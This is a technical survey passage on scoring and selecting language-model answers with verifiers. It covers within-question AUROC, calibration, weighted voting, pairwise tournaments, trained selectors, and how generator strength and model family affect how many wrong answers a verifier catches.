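The two questions together have four correct and four wrong answers, which make 16 correct-wrong pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 12 of them, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75. Within the easy question, only one of the three correct answers, at 0.95, scores higher than the wrong answer, at 0.92. Within the hard question, the correct answer, at 0.20, scores higher than the wrong answers at 0.15 and 0.10 but lower than the one at 0.25. The correct answer therefore scores higher in three of the six within-question pairs, which gives a within-question AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing.

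Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relationship as a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here λ is the share of pairs whose answers belong to the same question. In the example, λ is 6/16 and the AUROC between questions is 0.9, which gives 0.75 again. With many questions, λ becomes tiny. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), 99.05% of pairs contained answers to different questions. One measure of a generator's confidence in its own tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but only 0.583 within questions.

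A score based only on the question gives every answer to that question the same value, so its AUROC within questions is exactly 0.5. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tested such a score, using the known difficulty of each task to predict whether AI agents would fail. The score's pooled AUROC was 0.945. Bulut reconstructed a published method for predicting success from a model's internal activity after four tokens of its reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 pooled but 0.496 within problems.

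The gap between pooled and within-task AUROC can be much smaller for a verifier that reads the whole answer, because it has more information. Iyengar found that a language model judging software fixes had an AUROC of 0.79 pooled and 0.75 within tasks.

Performance also varies greatly from one question to the next. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, measured the AUROC of discriminative verifiers with 7 and 8 billion parameters on each question. The average was 0.865 on 83 programming problems but 0.597 on 27 competition mathematics problems. On a quarter of the mathematics problems, it was 0.443 or lower, so the verifier tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports a similar spread for another reward model, with a median of 0.92 but a mean of 0.79, because the model did very badly on some questions.

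Scores follow difficulty partly because verifiers recognise correct answers more reliably on easy questions. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues found this pattern across 15 verifiers, but the share of wrong answers rejected had no consistent relationship with difficulty. The low end of a pooled histogram may therefore contain many correct answers to hard questions.

Even a very high pooled AUROC doesn't guarantee good choices. Singh and colleagues' verifier reached an AUROC of 0.961 at telling faithful logical translations from unfaithful ones. But when it chose among eight translations, only some of which led to the right outcome, it picked one that did 63.5% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a random pick. The comparison is harsh, because an unfaithful translation can still lead to the right outcome, but the verifier's job in that test was to choose a translation.

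Only questions with both correct and wrong answers count towards within-question AUROC. Dughmi and colleagues average the AUROC of each question, which gives every question equal weight. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) instead pools all pairs of correct and wrong answers to the same question, which gives more weight to questions with many pairs. It estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions 2,000 times, since answers to the same question aren't independent.

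### Calibration

A verifier is *calibrated* if its scores match how often answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers with scores near 0.8 are right. A common measure is *expected calibration error*. It sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{average score}_b - \text{share correct}_b\bigr|$$

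Here n is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. If a bin has an average score of 0.9 but 70% of its answers are correct, its gap is 0.2.

Singh and colleagues compared generative and discriminative scoring with the same 27-billion-parameter base model. The generative version, which used the probability of "Yes" as its score, had a calibration error of 0.050, or 0.069 after further training on deliberately difficult wrong translations. The two discriminative versions, which scored a translation step by step, had errors of 0.119 and 0.132. The generative scores were better calibrated, but the generative model wrote no critique, so the result doesn't show how written reasoning affects calibration. The extra training improved the pooled AUROC slightly, from 0.956 to 0.961, even though it made calibration worse.

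A system that returns the highest-scoring answer uses only the order of the scores, so calibration makes no difference. Calibration matters when a system compares scores with a fixed threshold, for example to decide whether to sample more answers. It can also matter in training. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes two verifiers that chose answers about equally well but differed in AUROC and calibration.

The chance that an answer is correct, given its score, also depends on the question. If p is the share of the generator's answers to that question that are correct, the chance after one Yes verdict is:

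$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{Yes}) = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

TPR and TNR are the verifier's true positive and true negative rates. With the rates used earlier (90% and 60%), an answer that gets a Yes has a 95% chance of being correct when p is 0.9, but only 20% when p is 0.1. Eight Yes verdicts out of eight would raise that 20% to about 99% if the verifier's errors were independent. If the verifier always repeats its first verdict, the chance stays at 20%.

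Dughmi and colleagues therefore define the chance of success given a score separately for each question. Their search method doesn't require the value of this chance, but it does require that the chance never falls as the score rises. This requirement is weaker than calibration, and it held on average across their questions. But the low AUROCs on some mathematics problems suggest that it can fail on individual questions.

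Changing the generator can shift the whole distribution of scores. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For 16 of 19 reward models, the larger generator's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger generator's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19. A threshold tuned on a small generator's answers may therefore be too lenient for a larger one.

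### Ties and bunching at the top

Instead of breaking ties at random, a system can return the first tied answer. This works just as well if the answers are in the order the generator produced them, but not if they have been sorted, for example by length. The system can also write more critiques of only the tied answers, usually about five of the eight in the pool.

Averaging also reduces ties. Kwok and colleagues found that whole-number ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash tied in 26.7% of comparisons between two attempts at a command-line task. Averaging 16 ratings of each attempt cut this to 5.5%. Expected ratings never tied, and averaging 16 of them improved accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. The gains shrank as the number of ratings grew, which the researchers attribute partly to errors the ratings share.

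Having many answers tied at the top score does no harm if nearly all of them are correct, but if many are wrong, sampling a larger pool won't help much. Iyengar shows that as the pool grows, the chance of returning a correct answer approaches the share of top-scoring answers that are correct. If 30% of all answers have a perfect score and 60% of those are correct, accuracy levels off at 60%, even though larger pools contain more correct answers.

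Sometimes the bunching comes from how the system stores scores. Probabilities of 0.9996 and 0.99996 both become 1.000 when rounded to three decimal places. Storing more digits separates them, although such small differences may not help much in identifying the correct answer.

### Using every verdict

Taking the most common verdict or rating loses useful information. An answer with eight Yes verdicts out of eight and one with five out of eight both have a Yes majority, but their average scores are 1.0 and 0.625. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that ratings can lose information in the same way.

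The advantage depends on the scores having some spread, and Wang and colleagues found that explaining before scoring reduces that spread. For a verifier that reasons first, most of the useful spread has to come from sampling several critiques.

Where errors are hard to spot, the rare No verdicts may matter most. Suppose each critique has a 30% chance of finding the flaw in a wrong answer. A majority of eight critiques will usually accept the answer, but at least one will find the flaw 94% of the time. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) therefore rejects a proof if any check finds an error. Its results improved steadily with more checks, while majority voting barely changed them.

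This rule can be too strict for reranking. A correct answer that passes 90% of critiques has only a 43% chance of passing all eight. Averaging is a reasonable compromise because it still ranks the correct answer, at about 0.9, above the flawed one, at 0.7.

### Diagnosing a histogram

| Shape | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two bars at 0 and 1, with many ties | One verdict per answer | Sample several critiques and average them |
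| Separate but overlapping humps for correct and wrong answers | Errors that vary between critiques | Add critiques until selected accuracy stops rising |
| The same hump for correct and wrong answers | Guessing | Use a stronger verifier or train this one |
| Some wrong answers at or near 1 after many critiques | The same error in every critique | Change the verifier or the prompt, or add a tool |
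| Nearly all scores near the top | A lenient verifier or a coarse rating scale | Ask for specific errors, use expected ratings, or retrain on balanced data |
| Good separation overall but little within questions | Scores that follow difficulty | Judge the verifier by within-question AUROC, and train it on questions with both correct and wrong answers |
| Correct order, but scores too high or too low | Poor calibration or a new generator | Reset thresholds using labelled answers from the current generator |
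| A spike at one default value | Missing verdicts | Raise the token limit or sample replacements |

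## Selecting an answer from the pool

Different selection rules can pick different answers from the same scored pool, and the best rule depends on which errors the verifier tends to make.

### One pool under several rules

Suppose a generator writes eight solutions to a question. They reach three different final answers, and only A is correct. The scores are made up.

| Final answer | Solutions | Scores | Total score |
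|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 3 | 0.75, 0.60, 0.50 | 1.85 |
| B | 4 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 | 1.65 |
| C | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Returning the solution with the *highest score* gives C. This rule depends only on the order of the scores, and it works for any kind of output, including programs and essays. But a single badly overrated solution can make it return a wrong answer, and it doesn't take into account that A appears three times.

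A majority vote ignores the scores and returns B. Voting also does badly when a question has several correct answers, because they split the vote. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to complete a chess move by naming a legal destination square. A single answer was right 57.3% of the time, while the most common of eight answers was right 52.7% of the time.

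A *score-weighted vote* adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} r_i$$

In this rule, a_i is the final answer of solution i and r_i is its score. The rule returns A, which gets 1.85, compared with 1.65 for B and 0.95 for C. Zhang and colleagues found that weighting improved on a plain majority vote on competition mathematics. Weighting by a discriminative verifier's scores took 2.5 times as many solutions to reach the same accuracy as weighting by the scores of their critique-writing verifier.

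A weighted vote needs final answers that a program can match, which rules out essays and most code. Its result also depends on the size of the scores, so calibration matters. Suppose a more lenient verifier moved every score in the example halfway towards 1. The order would stay the same and C would still have the highest score, but the totals would become about 2.4 for A and 2.8 for B, so the weighted vote would return B.

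*Filtering* discards every solution that scores below a threshold and takes a majority vote among the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, three A solutions, one B and one C pass, so the system returns A. With a threshold of 0.3 every solution passes and B wins, and with 0.8 only C passes. Filtering therefore needs labelled answers to set the threshold, and a fallback for pools where nothing passes.

A lenient threshold is usually safer when discarding answers before comparing the rest. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 nano wrote eight fixes for each of 500 software problems and then judged them. Choosing among all eight by comparing them in pairs solved 75.8% of the problems. First discarding the fixes that the model had approved in none of five critiques raised this to 76.4%, or three more problems. Keeping only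 the fixes it had approved in all five gave 76.0%.

The last option is to return a *shortlist* of k answers for a stronger model, a test suite or a person to check. In the example, a shortlist of the two highest-scoring answers contains C and A, so a reliable checker would pick A. A shortlist of the highest-scoring answer and the most common one would contain C and B, so the checker couldn't pick A.

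Cutting the pool too far can reduce accuracy. Sunkaraneni and colleagues solved 72.5% of the problems when they compared only three of the eight fixes, 73.9% when they compared four, and 76.2% when they compared all eight. These runs used no critiques of individual fixes, so a shortlist based on good scores might reduce accuracy less.

### When the verifier spoils a correct majority

Suppose five solutions reach the correct answer D, with scores of 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.25, while three reach a wrong answer E, with scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65. This could happen if the correct solutions use a method that the verifier can't evaluate reliably.

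A plain majority vote returns D. E has the highest single score and the larger total score (2.15 against 1.60), and it is the only answer left after filtering at 0.5. The two highest-scoring solutions both give E, so a shortlist should contain different answers rather than just different solutions.

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) found this on a large scale in *The Majority is not always right*. (A different Zhao and colleagues wrote *GenPRM*.) They sampled 128 solutions per question from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, and divided them into pools of eight. Two discriminative reward models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, scored the solutions. The questions came from the 2025 editions of AIME, a US high-school competition, and HMMT, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

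| Rule | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled solution | 69.3% | 46.0% |
| Majority vote | 78.7% | 56.4% |
| Highest score, 7-billion scorer | 70.9% | 44.2% |
| Highest score, 72-billion scorer | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Weighted vote, 7-billion scorer | 68.2% | 36.1% |
| Weighted vote, 72-billion scorer | 66.0% | 41.5% |

Choosing the highest-scoring answer was hardly better than picking at random, and the weighted vote was worse. This is surprising because weighting usually gives results close to those of the other two rules. Negative scores may explain it. Many reward models can produce them, and when they are summed, an answer's total falls each time it appears with a negative score, so it is safer to convert scores to positive numbers before a weighted vote.

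These scorers write no reasoning, so the figures don't show how well a small generative verifier would do. But Guan and Du found a milder version of this result with prompted language models as verifiers. On 300 difficult multiple-choice questions, a majority vote among eight answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 48.0% of the time. The answer with the most approvals from five differently prompted copies of a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 46.3% of the time, a difference of five questions.

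A verifier helps more when majority voting does poorly. Zhao and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter generator with its long reasoning switched off. On AIME 2025, majority voting got only 15.4%, while the 72-billion-parameter scorer's top choice got 18.6%.

### Comparing answers in pairs

A verifier can also compare two solutions directly and choose the better one. The two may differ at the step where one goes wrong, which can help the verifier find the error.

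Sunkaraneni and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, judge eight solutions per question from an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM-Plus, a set of altered school-mathematics problems. When it judged each solution separately, Qwen3-1.7B accepted 96% of correct solutions and rejected 65% of wrong ones, but several solutions tied for the top score in 93% of pools. Breaking the ties by position gave 62.8% accuracy, below the 66.9% from a majority vote. Comparing the solutions in pairs gave 75.5%. The maximum possible was 83.6%, the share of pools that contained a correct solution.

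The same verifier also judged a 3-billion-parameter generator's solutions to harder mathematics problems. Pairwise comparison reached 71.2% accuracy and a majority vote 58.6%, while perfect selection would have reached 75.0%. Here the verifier was smaller than the generator, though it was also newer and could reason at length. The baseline for pairwise comparison in the GSM-Plus test was weak, since a majority vote among the tied solutions would have made better use of the separate verdicts.

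The order in which the verifier reads two solutions can affect its choice. Guan and Du found that GPT-5-mini chose the first of two GPT-5.2 solutions only 32% to 36% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose it about half the time. The usual remedy is to ask twice, swapping the order the second time. If the two verdicts disagree, Sunkaraneni and colleagues record a tie, while Guan and Du choose at random.

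Comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for a pool of eight, not counting swapped or repeated comparisons. The system can then return the solution with the most wins. A knockout tournament takes only seven comparisons, in three rounds, but one wrong verdict can eliminate a correct solution. In Guan and Du's tests, the smaller verifiers chose the correct solution in 78% to 92% of matches between a correct and a wrong one. If a verifier chooses correctly in 85% of these matches, independently each time, a lone correct solution among eight wins the tournament with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. With four correct solutions in the pool, one of them wins about 96% of the time.

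The tournament's draw and format seem to matter less than the quality of the comparisons. Guan and Du redrew the bracket five times for GPT-5.2's solutions to 93 HMMT problems, and accuracy ranged from 36.6% to 40.9%. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' software test, 74.6% of the problems were solved with a knockout and 75.8% by comparing all pairs.

Between these two extremes, each solution can face a few random opponents. Counting wins is then unfair, because some solutions face stronger opponents than others. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each solution a strength s and choosing the strengths that best explain the results:

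$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

A solution whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's should win about 73% of the time. Beating a strong opponent therefore raises a solution's estimated strength more than beating a weak one does.

*OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the Zhou and colleagues cited earlier) used this model to rank 20 programs per problem with 40 comparisons instead of the 190 needed for every pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and judged the programs. On 500 pairs, it was 86% accurate when comparing the two programs directly and 59% when judging each one separately.

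That large advantage did not carry over directly to selection. On the 64 hardest problems, the 40 comparisons led to a correct program 23% of the time, while judging each program separately 14 times, for 280 judgments in all, led to one 26% of the time. Comparison was probably more efficient, since it came close with a seventh as many judgments, but it didn't lead to better choices from the original pool. The system's much higher final figure of 50% also depended on rewriting the programs between rounds.

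The aspects a verifier checks can matter as much as whether it compares solutions or judges them separately. Guan and Du had five verifiers compare each pair of solutions, each checking a different aspect, such as edge cases or units. On HMMT with GPT-5.2 as the generator, accuracy was 39.8%, compared with 26.9% for a majority vote. When the verifiers checked the same five aspects but approved solutions individually instead of comparing them, accuracy was 36.6%. Asking five times which solution was better, without naming any aspect, gave only 31.2%.

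Pairwise comparison can also favor answers that fail the task. In one of Sunkaraneni and colleagues' tests, the generator had to write text that included every concept on a list. Choosing by pairwise comparison reduced the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%. For that task, using a program to check for the required concepts would work better than relying on a model's general preference.

### Choosing from a list in one reading

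A verifier can read the whole pool at once and choose the best solution instead of running many comparisons. In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model the question and a numbered list of solutions. They prompted it to group the solutions by final answer, look for contradictions and errors, compare the remaining solutions and finish with the number of the best one.

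A test of GenSelect used 256 competition problems, with QwQ-32B both writing and selecting the solutions. A single solution was right 60.0% of the time on average, and a majority vote over 64 solutions was right 68.4% of the time. Judging each solution separately got 69.1%, and GenSelect got 72.1%. Repeating the selection eight times and taking a majority vote over the choices raised GenSelect's accuracy to 73.4%.

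The main practical limit is context length. QwQ-32B can handle 40,960 tokens, including its own reasoning, so a list of more than about 16 solutions is hard to fit. Toshniwal and colleagues used summaries of the solutions after finding that the full reasoning gave no significant benefit. For larger pools, they ran a knockout between groups. With 64 solutions, the model picks a winner from each of four groups of 16 and then chooses among the four winners. This takes five comparisons, whereas a pairwise knockout takes 63. Accuracy was almost the same with groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 solutions.

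Smaller models may cope less well with long lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that as the number of options grew, models increasingly chose options near the start, even though the correct ones were spread evenly. The effect was stronger in smaller models. Reversing the index numbers showed that the bias came mainly from the order of the options, not from a preference for low numbers. Some lists in that study were far longer than eight options, and one test used 160, so the bias may be weaker in a typical pool. Shuffling the solutions and repeating the selection is a sensible precaution, and Toshniwal and colleagues did this 32 times in their final tests.

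Whether to read candidates together or score each one separately can depend on the task. In *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026), separate scoring got 62.6% on one candidate-selection test, while the best method that read the whole set got 41.6%. On yes-or-no judgments about function calls, reading the whole set got 75.9% and separate scoring got 60.9%. The paper attributes part of the gap on the first test to label-based scores, which can change with a candidate's position.

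A single reading also produces only a choice, with no scores for the other solutions. A system that needs a shortlist or a measure of confidence has to repeat the selection and count how often each solution wins.

### Training a small model to choose

Choosing an answer from a list is hard for a small model that hasn't been trained to do it. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B for this task, then had it choose among solutions from models up to about five times its size.

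The researchers built the mathematics training data from 37,000 problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved less than half the time, and sampled solutions from that same model. Each training example listed between 2 and 16 solutions. At least one was correct, so that a right choice was always possible. No more than half were correct, so a random choice would earn the reward at most half the time. A program had already labelled every solution by checking its final answer. The researchers built a similar set of programming examples, using unit tests to label the programs, and discarded any prompt longer than 16,000 tokens.

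Separate selectors were trained for mathematics and code. Each selector reasoned about a list of solutions, chose one, and earned a reward if it was correct. It made 16 attempts at each mathematics list or 8 at each code list. The training method, DAPO, is a variant of GRPO, which was used to train AgentV-RL.

In the main tests, the selectors chose among eight solutions. The table shows results with Qwen3-8B as the generator and a selector trained on mathematics. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and it has no majority-vote result because programs have no single final answer to count.

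| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled solution (pass@1) | 69.2% | 40.4% | 55.8% |
| Untrained 1.7-billion selector | 72.9% | 46.3% | 55.6% |
| Majority vote | 76.7% | 50.0% | – |
| Trained 1.7-billion selector | 78.3% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| Untrained 8-billion selector | 78.3% | 55.8% | 58.3% |
| Perfect selection (pass@8) | 86.7% | 56.7% | 67.0% |
| Headroom recovered by the trained selector | 52% | 97% | 5% |

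Before training, the small selector did worse than a majority vote on both mathematics tests. After training, it did better than the vote and matched an untrained selector the size of the generator. With Qwen3-4B as the generator, the trained selector scored 73.3% on AIME 2025, against 72.6% for a majority vote, and 55.4% on HMMT 2025, against 50.0%. It recovered 54% of the headroom on AIME, 75% on HMMT and 10% on LiveCodeBench. All of its training solutions came from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so what it learned carried over to stronger generators of the same family.

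The mathematics tests have only 30 questions each. With Qwen3-8B, the trained selector's lead over a majority vote is half a question on AIME 2025 and about two questions on HMMT 2025. The reported error bars on its accuracy, ±1.8 and ±1.2 points, describe only the variation between eight runs. A different set of 30 questions could easily change an accuracy figure by 7 to 9 points. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more reliable because every method was tested on the same questions.

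The 97% on HMMT 2025 looks especially dependent on the particular pool. The selector nearly always chose a correct solution on the 17 questions where the pool had one. But Zhao and colleagues, who drew 128 solutions per question from the same generator, measured a pass@8 of 65.5% on HMMT 2025, compared with 56.7% for this pool. Their sampling settings may have differed, but a pool with correct solutions to more questions would probably have given the selector more chances to choose wrongly.

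Zhao and colleagues' own method supports the broader finding. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to read eight solutions and write a final one, either by copying or correcting one of them or by combining several. Given solutions from Qwen3-8B, it scored 79.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 78.7% for a majority vote, and 60.7% on HMMT 2025, compared with 56.4%. On solutions from the 1.7-billion-parameter generator, the gains were largest when the most common answer appeared only a few times. When most of the solutions agreed, the trained model did about as well as a majority vote.

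The mix of training examples mattered too. On HMMT 2025, again with solutions from the 1.7-billion-parameter generator, the untrained model scored 27.9%. Training only on pools where the majority was wrong raised this to only 28.7%. Adding one pool with a correct majority for every two with a wrong one gave 32.1%. Keeping every available pool, most of which had a correct majority, gave only 28.9%.

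On code, the selector trained by Toshniwal and colleagues gained only about half a point over a single program from Qwen3-8B, which is less than the error bars. The selector trained on code did hardly better, at 56.5%. The researchers give two reasons. First, unit tests are a noisier training signal than checking a mathematical answer, because a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests and a correct one can fail over formatting or an unusual case. Second, choosing between programs requires attention to more things at once, including the algorithm, its speed, edge cases and implementation details. The untrained 8-billion-parameter selector recovered only 22% of the headroom on the same programs, so the selector's size is only part of the difficulty.

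## When the verifier's signal is informative and when it is noise

How informative a verifier's approval is depends on how often the generator is right, what share of correct answers the verifier accepts, and what share of wrong ones it rejects. The same verifier can therefore be useful with one generator and nearly useless with another.

### What an acceptance is worth

Accuracy among accepted answers follows from the formula used earlier for a single Yes verdict, with p now standing for the generator's overall accuracy. It is the share of answers that are both correct and accepted, p × TPR, divided by the share accepted in total, p × TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR). Subtracting p gives the verifier gain, which simplifies to:

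$$\text{gain} = \frac{p(1-p)(\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1)}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

Reranking gains little when p(1 − p) is small, which happens when the generator is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. It gains nothing when TPR + TNR − 1 is zero, because the verifier then accepts wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones.

The table works through two cases. The two true negative rates come from a real experiment described below, and the other inputs are made up.

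| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 98% |
| True negative rate | 68% | 17% |
| Share of answers accepted | 61% | 95% |
| Accuracy among accepted answers | 74% | 83% |
| Gain | 24 points | 2.5 points |

In the second case, the verifier accepts 98% of correct answers, but it also accepts 83% of wrong ones. The stronger generator also leaves less room for improvement, but that is a smaller problem. If the verifier had kept its rates of 90% and 68%, the gain would still have been about 12 points.

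### Hard questions and lost correct answers

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues measured both rates for every pairing of 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters). Each model made 64 attempts at each of 4,444 problems, which came from 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model also judged a sample of every model's solutions, writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average share of correct solutions across all 15 models.

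Verifiers accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems, often because they tried to solve the problem themselves and got it wrong. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in five different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two balls that now share a colour, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. A 3-billion-parameter generator got this right, but GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer.

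Zhou and colleagues used another language model to check GPT-4o's critiques for mistakes in GPT-4o's own solutions. On hard problems, it found such mistakes in 39.1% of the critiques that rejected a correct answer, which leaves most of the false rejections unexplained.

When a question has few possible answers, a verifier that solves it again can do worse than guessing. Suppose there are three options and the verifier always chooses a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer and accepts about half of the wrong answers, because they match its own. Its true positive rate is 0% and its true negative rate is 50%, while a coin toss would get 50% on both. The verifiers did fall below chance on hard reasoning questions.

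False rejections matter most on hard questions because few of the candidate answers are correct. A verifier that accepts 60% of correct answers will reject a lone correct candidate 40% of the time. With four correct candidates, it will reject all of them less than 3% of the time, assuming its errors are independent.

Difficulty also affected the true negative rate of two models that reasoned at length, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. As problems got easier, both models became better at accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. A small reasoning model used as the verifier is therefore likely to make both kinds of mistake more often on hard questions.

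### Strong generators make convincing errors

The generator's strength mainly affected the true negative rate. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong mathematics solutions but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. To make the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

Weak generators often make errors that a verifier can spot without solving the problem. When asked for the probability that two numbers chosen from the first six primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the solution. As generators improved, contradictions, arithmetic slips and missing final answers became less common among their wrong solutions. Strong generators more often overlooked a case early and then reasoned consistently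 from there.

The drop from 68% to 17% comes from comparing two very different generators. One of them, Qwen3-32B, has the same developer as the verifier, so the two may share blind spots. But the decline appeared with nearly every verifier and in all three subject areas, and in mathematics it also appeared with different prompts and with a 235-billion-parameter verifier. Using a verifier larger than the generator helped little, since the 72-billion-parameter verifier was more than twice the size of the generator whose errors it missed.

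Verification helped weak and middling generators most. On 181 fairly easy math problems, Google's Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. Across whole subject areas, verification usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker generator and a stronger one. This is discouraging for pairing a small verifier with a large generator, because the large generator's errors are the hardest to catch.

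### Where solving ability matters

Zhou and colleagues measured verification by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across all problems, models that were better at solving were also better at verifying, but the relationship changed with problem difficulty.

Balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own solving accuracy on problems of medium difficulty, but levelled off on hard ones. In one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1. A model that can solve a problem can evidently still miss a subtle flaw in another model's solution, so a verifier's benchmark scores are a poor substitute for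 testing its verdicts.

The researchers also compared Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as verifiers. The 7-billion-parameter model came close to GPT-4o in three cases. On very easy questions, both accepted nearly all correct answers. On very hard ones, GPT-4o's extra ability hardly improved its judgement. When the answers came from strong generators, both models missed many errors. On reasoning questions, both rejected fewer than half of the strongest generator's wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did.

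In all these cases, neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. Zhou and colleagues consider this of little practical value. That seems harsh for gains near 10 points, but they compared the accepted answers with a random sample of the generator's answers. A majority vote would have been harder to beat, and a small verifier that matches a large one is useful only if both beat that vote.

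### Testing verifier gain by resampling

*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, by Lu and colleagues, examines which pairs of models work well together. They evaluated 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine datasets. Their main analysis used the 21 models that had been post-trained to follow instructions or reason. The others were base models, which had no post-training.

They argue that verifier gain is a better guide than the accuracy of the verdicts. To test this, they used 12 of the smaller models, pairing each generator with each verifier to make 144 combinations. For every question, the generator kept answering until the verifier accepted an answer. If the verifier accepted none in ten attempts, the system kept the last one. Pairs with a higher predicted gain improved more, and the prediction was more accurate with ten attempts than with three. The prediction is useful because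 it needs only one round of verdicts on existing answers.

However, the predicted gain can be too large because the calculation pools all questions. Suppose a generator always solves half of the questions and never solves the other half, so its overall accuracy is 50%. If the verifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 60%, the formula predicts that accuracy will rise to 69%. It would actually stay at 50%, because resampling can't produce a correct answer to a question the generator never solves. Pooled AUROC is misleading in the same way when questions differ in difficulty. Calculating the gain for each question and then averaging, as Zhou and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

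### Choosing a verifier from another family

Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when a model judged its own answers. Gains were somewhat larger when it judged models from the same family, such as other sizes of Qwen3, and largest when it judged models from other families. Stronger models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

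One possible reason is that verifiers favour solutions that resemble their own. To test this, the researchers converted every solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar each pair of models' solutions were. The more similar they were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Among the 108 pairs of models from different families, greater similarity also went with smaller gains.

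Self-verification may also help less when the generator has already checked its work, because a second check may find few more mistakes. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Consistent with this explanation, post-training Qwen models reduced their gain from self-verification and increased their gain from judging other model families' solutions.

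But these comparisons also mix model family with generator strength. When a Qwen3 model judges its own family, the generators are strong. Some of the generators from other families are weaker, and their errors are easier to catch. Part of the apparent advantage of judging a different family may therefore be the effect of generator strength that Zhou and colleagues found.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that every verifier it tested was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. The answers were to questions about medical images, and the verifiers weren't told which model had written each one. The result held after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were. A verifier related to the generator may have a similar problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors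 are more strongly correlated when they share a developer or base architecture. It also found stronger correlations among more accurate models, so choosing a verifier from a different model family may help less as models improve.

A verifier's ability and its model family both matter. *PROVE* (2026), another test on medical images, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.821 when GPT-5.4 judged several models' answers, compared with 0.726 when models judged their own. But GPT-5.4 reached 0.801 on its own answers, while the other models reached about 0.65 on theirs, so much of the improvement probably came from using a better verifier.

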